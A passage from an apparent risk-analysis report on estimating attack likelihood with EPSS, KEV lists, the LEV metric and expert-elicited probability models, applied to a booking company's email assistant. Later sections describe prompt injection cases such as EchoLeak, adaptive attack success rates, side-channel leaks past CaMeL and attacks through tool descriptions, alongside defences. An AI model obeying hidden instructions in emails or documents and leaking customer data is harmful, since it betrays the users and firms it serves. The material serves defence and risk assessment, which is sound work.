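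A likelihood score needs more than that, however, because the sensors record attempts anywhere in the world, whether or not they succeed. FIRST's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that EPSS takes no account of an organisation's own environment or protective controls, so a company sees the same score whether or not it has fixed the vulnerability. In this approach, a public exploit can raise the estimate, but a mitigation doesn't change it unless the scorer adds a separate estimate of the chance that an attempt succeeds.

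### Known exploited vulnerabilities

For a vulnerability already under attack, a scorer can consult a list of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) maintains the best-known one. CISA lists a vulnerability only if attackers have already used it, so a researcher's demonstration is not enough. The vulnerability must also have a CVE number, matter to the US government or critical infrastructure, and have some remedy. Once it is listed, federal agencies must fix it, usually within two weeks.

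*Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring, 2025), a NIST white paper, counted 1,228 entries in CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities in December 2024. That was about 0.5% of all CVEs, a tenth of the share that Jacobs and colleagues had found exploited. CISA's narrower scope explains some of the gap, and attacks that CISA doesn't know about may explain more, so a vulnerability that isn't on the list may or may not have been exploited. Entries normally stay on the list for good, so a listing doesn't show that attacks are continuing, and its date doesn't show when they started, as *Ties at the Top* (2026) points out.

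### Deriving LEV

Mell and Spring proposed a way to estimate what such lists miss. They use past EPSS scores to calculate the probability that someone has already observed exploitation of a given vulnerability, a metric they call Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities (LEV).

Take two consecutive 30-day windows. The chance that both stay quiet is the chance that the first does, multiplied by the chance that the second does given a quiet first. If the EPSS scores at the start of the windows are p₁ and p₂, Mell and Spring put this at (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Every further window adds a factor. Subtracting the product from 1 gives the chance of at least one observed exploitation:

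LEV ≥ 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₜ)

The last window is usually shorter than 30 days, so the formula scales its score down in proportion. The formula gives a lower bound because Mell and Spring regard EPSS scores as too low for any vulnerability that attackers have used before. Past use shows that the vulnerability is worth exploiting, that attackers can reach it and that they have a working tool.

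They then combine all three sources by taking the highest:

composite = max(EPSS, KEV, LEV)

KEV counts as 1 for a listed vulnerability and 0 for any other.

One of their examples is CVE-2023-1730, a flaw in a customer-support plugin for websites built with WordPress. Between May 2023 and December 2024 it went through 20 windows. Three had a score of 0, eight had 0.05, four had 0.06, and the other five had 0.04, 0.08, 0.10, 0.13 and 0.16. The chance that every window stayed quiet is

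0.95⁸ × 0.94⁴ × 0.96 × 0.92 × 0.90 × 0.87 × 0.84 ≈ 0.30

so LEV is about 0.70, although no single score was above 0.16. The EPSS score for the last window was 0.08 before scaling. If the flaw was not on the KEV list, the composite is max(0.08, 0, 0.70) = 0.70. If it was, the composite is 1.

That 0.70 mostly describes the previous 19 months rather than forecasting attacks. Mell and Spring say the composite serves a changed goal, which is to repair vulnerabilities that attackers have used as well as those they will use. A scorer who wants the chance of an attack next month should not copy the 0.70 into a likelihood score.

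The derivation is also weak because it needs the chance of exploitation given that none happened before, but FIRST describes EPSS as a forecast by someone who doesn't know whether any did. Suppose that attackers exploit the same 5% of a certain kind of vulnerability every month and never exploit the rest. An accurate EPSS would give each vulnerability 5% every month. After 20 months, LEV would put each at 64%, when the true figure is still 5%. Real attacks are less regular, but attackers do return to the same vulnerabilities, so LEV could be far too high even though it is stated as a lower bound.

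Mell and Spring's totals are consistent with that suspicion but don't prove it. Under LEV, an estimated 1.5% of vulnerabilities published since March 2023 have been exploited, compared with 14.6% of the whole CVE list. The second figure is almost three times the share that Jacobs and colleagues had found. Mell and Spring attribute this partly to less accurate early scores. They also say that dependence between scores may cause error, and that LEV's margin of error is unknown because the data needed to test it are not public.

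### Past exploitation in EPSS version 5

FIRST gives two reasons why EPSS scores don't take into account attacks already under way. One is that sensors can detect exploitation but can't prove its absence, so a model that relied on recent sightings would give a very low score to any vulnerability whose exploitation the sensors had missed. The other is that security companies donate the data, and a score that changed with their sightings would reveal the information they sell. FIRST advises users who have direct evidence of exploitation to trust it over the EPSS score.

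Version 5 appears to keep this policy. Its announcement mentions no such new input, and Empirical Security's *Empirical Foundation*, published after the release, states that EPSS "ignores real-time exploitation telemetry". That page advertises a paid model that does include this telemetry, so the company has a reason to stress the difference, but it also knows what both models contain.

Past exploitation still affects EPSS scores indirectly. Version 3 used presence on CISA's KEV list as an input, and the FIRST model description that ThreatCluster reproduces also includes it. Being listed may have a strong effect on a vulnerability's score. Netzer (2026), in *EPSS Score Is Predictive, but Late*, followed 22 of the 122 vulnerabilities that CISA listed between October 2025 and March 2026. All 22 scores rose on the second day after listing, and the median movement was 121 times larger after listing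 than before it. Attackers had been using at least eight of the 22 before CISA listed them. Netzer works for a company that sells a rival source of intelligence and doesn't explain how she chose the 22, and the scores predate version 5. But it is hard to attribute to chance that every score rose on the same day after listing.

For these vulnerabilities, the EPSS score partly reflected their addition to the KEV list. A scorer who raises an estimate for a new KEV entry, and again for a higher EPSS score two days later, would be counting the same evidence twice.

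### EchoLeak and other flaws in AI products

CISA's list includes AI software. In May 2025 the agency added a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, that let anyone who could reach the server run code on it without logging in (CVE-2025-3248). Exploiting it doesn't require tricking a language model, because the flaw is a missing check on a web request, a kind of fault that sensors have detected in ordinary software for years.

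EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) is the closest case to the booking company's problem that has a CVE number. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, leak private data without the user clicking anything. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10. According to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025), Microsoft had fixed it by the time of disclosure in June 2025, customers had nothing to install, and there was no evidence of malicious use.

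Its EPSS score was only 0.126% in early July 2025, 0.14% on July 13 and 0.369% on July 16, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). GCVE's record (2025) shows a score of 7.17% by November 16, 2026, higher than for 94% of all scored vulnerabilities. Undated readings elsewhere range from 3.4% on vuln.today's *CVE-2025-32711* to 19.40% on stack.watch's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), so the score did not rise steadily between those dates.

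The forecast is now more than fifty times its initial value, yet no known attack explains the rise. OpenCVE doesn't show the flaw as a KEV entry. CISA listed exploitation as "none" in the GCVE record, but it made that assessment three days after publication, so it is weak evidence about the 17 months since. Published code is one possible cause, since cvefeed.io's *CVE-2025-32711* counts six public repositories with exploits or demonstrations. FIRST doesn't release the model, so outsiders can't tell how much each input contributed.

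Changes to the EPSS model can also move a score. On June 15, 2026, the day version 5 was released, the score for one unrelated flaw fell from 13.40% to 1.10%, according to cvelogic's *CVE-2025-5366*, and another's rose from 11.18% to 42.35%, according to cvelogic's history of CVE-2025-32813. Attackers are unlikely to have changed their minds about both flaws overnight, so it makes sense to check whether the model changed before treating a rising EPSS score as news about attackers.

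If the 7.17% is accurate and stays the same for a year, and 30-day windows are independent, the chance of at least one observed attempt in twelve windows is 1 − (1 − 0.0717)¹² ≈ 59%. But Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, where Microsoft has applied the fix for everyone. If the fix holds, any attempts will fail, and the chance of a leak through EchoLeak is close to zero whatever the EPSS score.

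Gaps in detection are another reason to doubt that the score means much for prompt injection. The sensors behind version 3 mainly looked for known patterns, or signatures, in network traffic. Version 4 added malware activity and detections on individual computers. An email in ordinary English, delivered through a normal mail server to an assistant in the cloud, might trigger none of these. A low score could therefore reflect the limits of the sensors as much as a lack of attacks.

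Scores also vary widely between similar Copilot flaws. cvelogic's *CVE-2025-53787* gives one flaw a score of 2.79% in June 2026, and cvelogic's *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) gives another an undated score of 0.08%. Like the flaw discussed above, both let outsiders obtain information from Microsoft's assistant, but the three scores differ by a factor of up to 90.

ATLAS labels prompt injection "realized", meaning that criminals have used it, and OWASP's incident data contain a few cases. But neither source records how many attempts were made or how many assistants were exposed to them.

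### An assistant without a CVE number

The booking company can't look up an EPSS score for its assistant. EPSS scores only vulnerabilities with a CVE number, and some types of weakness, such as misconfigurations, never get one, as CERT/CC notes in a post on the limits of EPSS. The company's problem is of that type. Its language model, mail connection and database may all work as intended. The danger comes from the company's decision to let one program read strangers' email, query every customer's records and send messages. Suppliers can't patch that decision, and no other organisation runs exactly the same combination.

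Even a flaw in a supplier's product can lack a usable record. On October 5, 2026, Empirical Security found at least 1,983 CVE numbers that appeared in public advisories or elsewhere but had no entry in the official CVE list, so tools that rely on the list miss them.

People can easily mistake a missing forecast for a forecast of zero, particularly when software sorts findings by EPSS score and puts blanks at the bottom. The company could look up the components that do have CVE numbers, such as its mail software or the framework behind the assistant, and treat those scores as forecasts about the components alone. It would be wrong to use EchoLeak's 7.17% for the whole system, because it concerns attempts against a product the company may not use. The 5% base rate would be just as wrong, since it covers software flaws that somebody found, described and numbered, and nobody knows whether attackers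 treat badly designed assistants the same way.

### Old rates and AI-written exploits

All these forecasts assume that attackers will keep behaving roughly as they have. Much of the record dates from a time when a skilled person needed days or weeks to write a working exploit, which gave attackers good reason to ignore most vulnerabilities. AI models can now do much of that work.

The share of published vulnerabilities with observed exploitation has changed little. It was about 5% for those published between 2009 and 2018. Jacobs and colleagues reported in 2023 that 12,243 of 192,035 vulnerabilities (6.4%) had observed exploitation by the end of 2022. Empirical Security now tracks more than 18,000 exploited vulnerabilities, nearly 6% of the roughly 318,000 published. The sensors changed over the years, so small differences between these figures mean little.

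Attacks can also increase while the share of published vulnerabilities that attackers exploit stays the same. AI helps people find vulnerabilities as well as exploit them, and every new discovery adds to the total. If the numbers of published and exploited vulnerabilities both double, the share doesn't change, but defenders face twice as many attacks. A lifetime share also doesn't show how soon attackers exploit a vulnerability, which matters a great deal for a 30-day forecast.

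In October 2026, the developers of PHP, a language that runs an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reports that researchers had found them in audits with the help of OpenAI and Google models. News of the flaws leaked early. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), many people expected attackers with AI to exploit the flaws before they were repaired, and organizations including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily restricted access to their sites. Five days after the fixes, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported successful attacks on decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but no mass exploitation.

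A forecast that someone would exploit the flaws within 30 days came true in under a week, though the wave of break-ins across the web that others might have predicted had not happened by then. Defenders reacted to these flaws with unusual urgency and may pay far less attention to the next one. The absence of a wave in the first week is therefore poor evidence about the next flaw, and it doesn't show that AI makes little difference.

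In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) reported that both OpenAI models took over its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed, without human help. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. Nobody was defending the network, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start, so the result isn't a success rate for attacks on real companies. But it does weaken the old argument that an attack on a small firm costs more than the firm's data are worth.

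EPSS will reflect such a change only after a delay. According to FIRST, the model learns from 12 months of past attacks, so if attackers speed up in one month, most of the training data will still come from slower months. During that delay, an EPSS score for a newly published flaw is more likely to be too low than too high. For the booking company, the change is smaller in one respect, because a prompt injection email never required much technical skill. But AI makes it easier to write hundreds of different versions, each tailored to one company's assistant, and none of these records would show how many arrived.

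## Probability models built on expert estimates

No record of attacks covers the booking company's assistant, so any probability that it will leak has to come partly from judgement. Analysts can break the attack into a chain of events, ask experts for an estimate and a range at each link, and calculate the overall probability. Rating scales also depend on judgement, but they reduce it to a word such as "moderate", so colleagues can't examine the judgement behind the rating.

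Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) argue for this approach in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, written on behalf of the AI safety organisation SaferAI. One of their arguments is that numerical forecasts can be proved wrong. A forecast that damage will rise tenfold fails if losses stay flat, while a forecast that it will rise "significantly" fits almost any outcome. Separate numbers also show which assumption most affects the result, where two experts disagree, and which further test would be worth paying for. Numbers can also be compared with a limit, such as the US aviation requirement that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Nobody could check whether a "low" rating meets that standard.

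Explicit probabilities also carry uncertainty through to the final estimate. If an expert thinks that between 1 and 40 gangs might attempt an attack, the calculation uses the whole range, whereas a lookup table like NIST's reduces it to one level. Finally, analysts can use Bayes' rule to calculate how far a new exploit should move a probability, but they have no such rule for revising a rating of "moderate".

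### SaferAI's method, from scenario to simulation

SaferAI's models estimate how much yearly damage AI adds by helping people attack ordinary companies and infrastructure. They do not cover attacks on AI systems.

The modellers start by choosing a scenario, which consists of an attacker, a target and a method. Existing lists of each yield 560 combinations. They drop the implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence targets, and favour those with a historical record. They then split the damage into four factors:

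expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × P(an attempt succeeds) × damage per success

The modellers describe the chance of success in the most detail, because an attempt involves several steps. If the attack needs every step, they use an AND gate, which multiplies the probabilities of the steps, each assuming that the earlier ones worked. If any one of several techniques is enough and the attacker can try them all, they use an OR gate, which gives 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…. A CHOICE gate covers cases where the attacker must commit to one technique, for instance because using a second would risk exposure. Smaller steps are easier to match with evidence, but a long list of them will miss routes that an expert would have allowed for if asked one broad question.

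The modellers next use statistics and past incidents to set baseline values for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI, and an outside expert reviews these values. To test the review, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities, along with the reasons for them, before sending the set to one reviewer. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, and a reviewer who spots planted errors may still miss errors he shares with the modellers.

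Experts then estimate how each factor changes as AI improves. They describe the AI's capability using benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. A typical question is how likely a criminal gang would be to develop a certain piece of malware if it had full access to an AI model that could solve coding tasks up to a given difficulty. Experts answer alone, discuss their answers, and then answer again. For each number, they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. One scenario can take an expert up to a month of part-time work.

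The last step is Monte Carlo simulation, which *CORTEX* also uses. The modellers fit a probability curve to each expert's range. On each run the computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves, and calculates the damage. Using one expert per run preserves the links between estimates that stem from the same opinion, such as a general belief that gangs are very capable.

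Multiplying the best guesses would be quicker, but it often gives a different answer. For quantities such as the number of gangs, the mean of the curve is

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

In an invented example with a lowest value of 2, a most likely value of 10 and a highest value of 48, the mean is 15. Using the most likely value as the estimate would understate the mean by a third, because the range extends much further above that value than below it.

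### Nine models of attacks made with AI

A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to nine scenarios. They range from an amateur sending fake invoices to a leading state stealing missile designs, and include data theft, ransomware and attacks on power grids. The study gives a full baseline for one scenario, in which gangs of about ten people break into small and medium-sized firms through flaws in internet-facing software, steal and encrypt the firms' data, and demand a ransom.

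Estimating a single factor, such as the number of such gangs, can involve a lot of guesswork. The modellers start from an estimated 700 "affiliates", criminals who use ransomware that other groups supply. They assume that about 200 of these are ten-person gangs, that 40% of those gangs target firms of the right size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in through software flaws. This gives about nine gangs, which they round to ten, with a range from 1 to 40. They estimate that each gang makes 200 attempts per year, with a range from 75 to 500.

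The main steps have these baseline probabilities:

| Step | Baseline chance of success |
|---|---|
| Getting into the network | 60% |
| Running malicious code | 50% |
| Gaining higher privileges | 70% |
| Spreading through the network | 65% |
| Encrypting the data | 80% |
| Getting the firm to pay | about 30% |

The first five probabilities multiply to about 11%, and including the probability that the victim pays lowers the chance of a ransom to about 3%. Ten gangs making 200 attempts each per year would break into and encrypt about 220 firms and collect about 65 ransoms. These are products of best guesses, so the simulation would give somewhat different figures.

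The estimate of 200 attempts also depends partly on the assumed success rate. Data on failed attacks are scarce, so two of the three calculations behind the estimate work backwards from successful ones. One starts from about 35 successful attacks per gang per year and divides by an assumed success rate of 10%, which gives 350 attempts. If the true rate were 5%, the same records would imply 700 attempts but still 35 successful attacks. A simulation that draws the number of attempts and the success rate independently leaves out this dependence, so it makes the damage look more sensitive to the success rate than the records justify.

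Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate the effect of AI, and nine accepted. These experts worked only on the ransomware scenario for smaller firms. The team also used five simulated experts for all nine scenarios. These were copies of the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 instructed to answer as, for example, a malware analyst or a defender of company networks. A human expert then checked the simulated estimates for implausible values.

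With the best AI systems of autumn 2025, expected damage was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and it rose most in the amateur's invoice fraud. Expected damage was higher still with a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in the study's two hacking benchmarks. No single factor explained the rise across scenarios. In the other two scenarios, expected damage fell. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools of the time would hinder skilled attackers, but they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which removed the high values that pull up a mean, so part of the fall is an artefact. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. AI systems have also improved a great deal since the study.

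The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs, than about probabilities. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. The simulated experts' estimates of probabilities were on average within 6% of the humans', but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the factors are multiplied, and the humans' estimate of the increase in total damage was sometimes more than ten times the simulated one. A total that can change tenfold depending on who supplies the inputs is a poor guide to the size of the risk.

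The experts also varied in how well they judged their own uncertainty. An expert whose estimate is far from the others' has reason to give a wide range. The correlation between the width of an expert's ranges and their distance from the group average ran from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, and averaged 0.38. One expert's estimate for attackers with AI was a third of the baseline for attackers without it, possibly because the expert had overlooked the baseline.

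But the method did show what the experts disagreed about. Some expected AI to help new ransomware gangs form by supplying technical skill. Others replied that the real barrier is getting accepted by a ransomware supplier, since the group LockBit had asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin. Researchers could investigate that question, but they could not have identified it from two teams' ratings of "high" and "moderate" alone.

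### Wide bands in probabilistic risk assessment

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) favors broad coverage over detail. Probabilistic risk assessment comes from industries such as nuclear power, where engineers trace the sequences of events that could damage a reactor core and estimate how likely each sequence is. The version for AI covers many kinds of harm to people, society and the environment. Assessors go through a list of the system's capabilities, knowledge and connections, and write scenarios for how each could lead to harm. In one example, which resembles the booking company's problem, an attacker plants a document with hidden instructions among the files that an AI system consults, and the system later forwards sensitive data to an outsider.

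Each scenario gets one of nine likelihood levels, which mostly differ by factors of ten. The top level covers odds from 1:1 to 1:10, and the bottom one covers anything rarer than one in a trillion. The level always refers to a stated period and a stated severity of harm. To reach it, assessors can split a scenario into parts, for example:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given misuse)

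Wide bands make sense for unprecedented disasters, where an exact figure would be falsely precise, but they are less suitable for an everyday attack on one assistant. For example, a filter that cut the yearly chance of a leak from 45% to 15% would still leave the booking company in the top band.

If assessors still disagree after comparing their reasoning, the framework uses the highest estimate. This protects against underestimating a risk, but it biases the result upward, because larger teams tend to produce higher maximums even if the extra members know nothing new. In SaferAI's simulation, by contrast, one pessimist among nine experts affects only about a ninth of the runs. Murray and colleagues object instead that the framework can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

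### Adapting the models to attacks on AI

SaferAI's models include an attack on an AI system at only one point, where criminals who want help from a commercial AI model usually have to get round its safeguards. Murray and colleagues assume that they can, because reports show that even leading models remain open to jailbreaks. This assumption sets the probability of getting round the safeguards to 1, so the safeguards do not lower the models' risk estimates. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a separate factor for access as safeguards improve.

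The booking company could reuse the four factors, the gates, the procedure for questioning experts and the simulation, but not the numbers. The step probabilities describe break-ins to company networks, and the benchmarks measure how well an AI system can hack, which has little to do with how easily an email can mislead one. The company would need probabilities for its own steps: the email reaches the assistant, the assistant follows the hidden instructions, it retrieves other customers' records, and the records reach the attacker. Attack success rates on the assistant or on comparable systems would replace benchmark scores. Murray and colleagues accept red-team results as possible evidence for their own probability models, but warn that such results apply to one AI model and quickly go out of date.

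### An exploit on a close system

Suppose the company wants to know whether a modestly skilled attacker can make its assistant leak customer records. The figures that follow are illustrative. The company starts at 50%, or odds of 1:1. Researchers then report a successful attack on a very similar system.

The company judges that the researchers had a 60% chance of success against the other system if its booking assistant has the weakness, and a 15% chance if it doesn't. The second figure is above zero because the other system could have a weakness that the booking assistant lacks. The likelihood ratio is 60 / 15 = 4, so the new odds are 4:1, a probability of 80%.

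A week later, a second report describes the same exploit. If the company multiplied by 4 again, it would get odds of 16:1, or 94%. But once an exploit is public, further reports of it are likely whether or not the booking assistant has the weakness. If the chance of a second report is 90% with the weakness and 88% without it, the ratio is 1.02 and the probability rises only from 80% to 80.4%. The company would learn more if a different team broke another similar system by a different method. If that result had a ratio of 2 after allowing for the first exploit, the probability would rise to 89%.

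The final probability depends as much on the starting estimate as on the exploit. With the same likelihood ratio of 4, a company's starting estimate of 20% would rise to 50%, and one of 80% would rise to 94%. Two teams can therefore agree on what an exploit proves and still report very different probabilities. A test result for the company's mail filter would enter the calculation in the same way.

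### From 80% to a yearly likelihood

The 80% is not the chance of a leak this year. It is the company's confidence that a weakness exists, and the company still has to multiply it by the chances that someone tries and that an attempt succeeds. If the chance that a modestly skilled attacker tries within the twelve months is 30%, and the chance that at least one attempt then succeeds on a vulnerable assistant is 50%, the yearly likelihood is

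0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 12%

This covers only modestly skilled attackers, so the company would have to add the risk from experts separately.

The 80% is the chance that the assistant has the weakness. There is a 20% chance that it doesn't, in which case every email from such an attacker will fail, so the chance of a leak can't go above 80% however many emails arrive. Treating the 80% as an independent success rate for each email would wrongly put the chance of a leak from three emails at about 99% (1 − 0.2³).

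A published exploit may also make attacks more common. If the chance that someone tries was 20% before the report, the yearly likelihood was 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 5%, and the report raised it to 12% by increasing two of the factors. Raising both isn't double counting, because the report is evidence about both whether the attack would work on the assistant and whether criminals will attempt it. A second story about the same exploit adds almost no evidence about whether the attack would work but could still attract more attackers. SaferAI's models leave out this link between the chance of success and the number of attackers, a simplification that Murray and colleagues acknowledge.

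The next table varies one factor at a time and keeps the other two at their central values.

| Factor | Low | Central | High | Yearly likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant has the weakness | 50% | 80% | 94% | 7.5% to 14% |
| Someone tries within the year | 10% | 30% | 60% | 4% to 24% |
| An attempt succeeds if the weakness exists | 20% | 50% | 80% | 5% to 19% |

The estimate ranges from 1% with all three factors low to 45% with all three high. A simulation would show how rarely such extremes coincide. On these figures, the chance that someone tries an attack matters most, so the company would probably learn more from searching its incoming mail for hidden instructions than from reading about another exploit like the one that prompted the new estimate.

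### Estimates about an opponent who adapts

Most of these inputs are guesses about people who will change their plans when they meet a defence. The comparison with nuclear power is weak here because a valve doesn't change how it fails in response to safety measures.

Murray and colleagues accept much of this. They note that cybercrime changes quickly. The gang Cl0p, for example, was once known for encrypting and stealing data, but now increasingly just steals it. Models will therefore need constant revision, and some will need replacing. The nine models also leave out new defences, on the grounds that attackers probably adopt AI faster than defenders.

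Murray and colleagues reply that published numbers let critics point to the exact estimate they think is wrong, so the models can improve, as safety analysis in aviation and nuclear power did over decades. In the meantime, they recommend using the results to make comparisons and set priorities. They also want to test the models by registering predictions before experiments on how much AI helps attackers. One model predicts that ransomware gangs will launch many more attacks once AI can solve a whole benchmark of real software flaws, and Murray and colleagues expect the increase to be large enough for security firms to notice. They concede that the cause would be hard to identify while both AI and attackers keep changing.

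This is a good argument against using a rating scale instead, because a "moderate" rating depends on the same guesses and makes them harder to correct. It is less convincing about how attackers adapt, because the nine models don't include alternative routes through a whole attack. Halving the chance of success at one step therefore halves the predicted number of successful attacks, although a real gang might find a way round that step.

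For simplicity, Murray and colleagues also set the gates' leak term to zero. This term is the chance that an attack succeeds by a route nobody has included in the model. Suppose the booking company knows of two independent ways to get records out, each with a 10% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 19%, and adding a 5% chance of some unknown route raises it only to 23%. If new controls cut each known route to 1%, the chance falls to 2% without the unknown route and 7% with it. The company's estimate therefore depends more on the unknown route as it blocks the known ones, even though its experts have the least evidence about that route.

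## Deciding without an estimate of the attack's success

An estimate that depends mostly on attack routes nobody has thought of is a poor basis for a decision. Some security engineers therefore skip the estimate, assume that a hidden instruction will eventually get past the model, and ask what the attacker could do next. For the booking company, this means designing the assistant as if a criminal will one day control it.

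The case for this assumption is that developers can make prompt injection succeed less often but don't know how to eliminate it, and attackers can keep trying. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites tests of adaptive attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025. The attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. A company that recorded 4.7% as its likelihood score might trust the model with far too much. Many published defences with excellent scores have also failed once attackers adapted to them.

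The same figures show that "certain" is an exaggeration. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the chance that at least one of a hundred would succeed would be 99%. The measured rate was 63%, which suggests that some tasks were much harder to attack than others. Certain success is therefore a cautious planning assumption that nobody has shown to hold for every system.

### The NCSC's "inherently confusable deputy"

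The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published guidance along these lines in December 2025. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's text. A language model has no such separation, so David C concludes that there may never be a complete fix for prompt injection.

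In security, a "confused deputy" is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can usually fix such a program, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". Developers should assume that an injection could let an attacker do anything the model's tools allow, and should limit those tools with ordinary software rules that don't depend on a model's judgement.

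One such rule, from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, the booking company's database would return only the sender's bookings while the assistant handled an email, so a hidden instruction could get nothing the sender couldn't get by asking. The company would also have to guard against forged sender addresses, for instance by sending replies only to the address on the booking.

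The guidance still recommends making attacks harder, for example by marking outside text as data. It also recommends logging failed tool calls, since attackers will probably need several tries to refine an attack. But it warns against filters that look for known bad phrases and against any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the assumption into a short checklist. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

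- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three properties should not work without human approval or some other reliable check. The booking assistant has all three and no supervision, so it breaks the rule. A newly published exploit or a good test result for the mail filter would not change that.

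Meta applies the rule to an "Email-Bot" with much the same problem. Its owner can let it read mail only from trusted senders, deny it access to private data, or restrict its sending, either to trusted recipients or to drafts a person has checked. The booking company can't use the first option, because its customers are strangers. Without private data, the assistant could answer questions about luggage limits but couldn't tell a customer whether Thursday's transfer is still on. Having staff approve every reply would work, but customers would no longer get an answer within a minute.

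Meta concedes that people may approve a warning without reading it, and that human approval doesn't suit some background tasks. Whoever applies the rule also has to find every way out of the system, and in the case study by Van hamme and colleagues, a sandbox alone left some of them open.

The rule is also coarse. On a strict reading, an assistant that can look up only the sender's own bookings still has all three properties, although an attacker could use it to retrieve only their own records.

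### CaMeL and its later tests

Some designs use one model to process untrusted text and another to plan what to do. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) describes "isolation" designs, in which the planning model receives only the user's trusted instructions. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025.

Suppose an employee asks an assistant to find Anna's address in some meeting notes and send her the minutes. CaMeL's planning model writes a short program to do this without seeing the notes. A second model, which can't use tools, reads the notes and extracts the address. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and tags each value with its origin and permitted readers. Before each tool call, it checks the tags against a security policy. A hidden instruction in the notes can't add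 a step to the program. It could make the second model return a false address, but the policy can block the email if that recipient isn't allowed to read the minutes.

The guarantee covers actions, so it doesn't stop a poisoned document from causing a misleading summary. Narisetty and colleagues also report that CaMeL's designers found ways to leak data indirectly. For example, an attacker might make the program fail only if a private value meets some condition, then learn about the value by checking whether the program fails.

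According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard security test for agents, compared with 84% for an undefended system. None of the attacks CaMeL was designed to stop succeeded. CaMeL used nearly three times as much text input and output, and developers have to rebuild an existing agent to use it.

Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) later tested CaMeL on four benchmarks in *RATION*, with less favourable results. The table shows results without a defence first, then with CaMeL.

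| Benchmark | Attack success rate | Tasks completed when nobody attacked |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 62.5% → 0.2% | 86.0% → 42.5% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% → 0.2% | 68.3% → 0.0% |
| ASB | 46.8% → 19.0% | 77.8% → 44.8% |
| DTap | 38.7% → 28.4% | 80.7% → 68.7% |

In AgentDyn's open-ended tasks, the agent has to change its plan as it learns more. CaMeL stopped almost every attack there but completed none of the tasks, so the result doesn't show that it can protect a useful assistant. On DTap, which uses an automated attacker, CaMeL stayed fairly useful, but more than a quarter of the attacks succeeded.

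These results may be consistent with the guarantee. Du and colleagues developed a rival defence, and they used a different model on AgentDojo from the one behind the 77% figure. Some attacks may also fall outside CaMeL's guarantee. Du and colleagues found that the adaptive attacks that beat their system mostly worked through the descriptions of the agent's tools, which they had assumed were trustworthy. CaMeL's planning model may be exposed in the same way.

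There is little evidence on how such designs fare against attackers who study them. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of permissions. It cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written to beat it succeeded 2.6% of the time. However, they used a small model and one handwritten attack, whose milder wording may have made the agent less likely to follow it. Progent also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45% to 27%. The researchers work for a company that builds similar tools, but they describe the result as preliminary.

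CaMeL fits the booking company badly because the stranger's email is the request, and a planning model that can't read the email can't plan a response. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) addresses this problem by letting only certain types of data reach the planning model. The booking company's reading model might pass on one of five request types and a booking number, but no free text. An attacker could still enter someone else's booking number, so the database would have to check that the booking belongs to the sender.

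### The assistant in an SSVC decision tree

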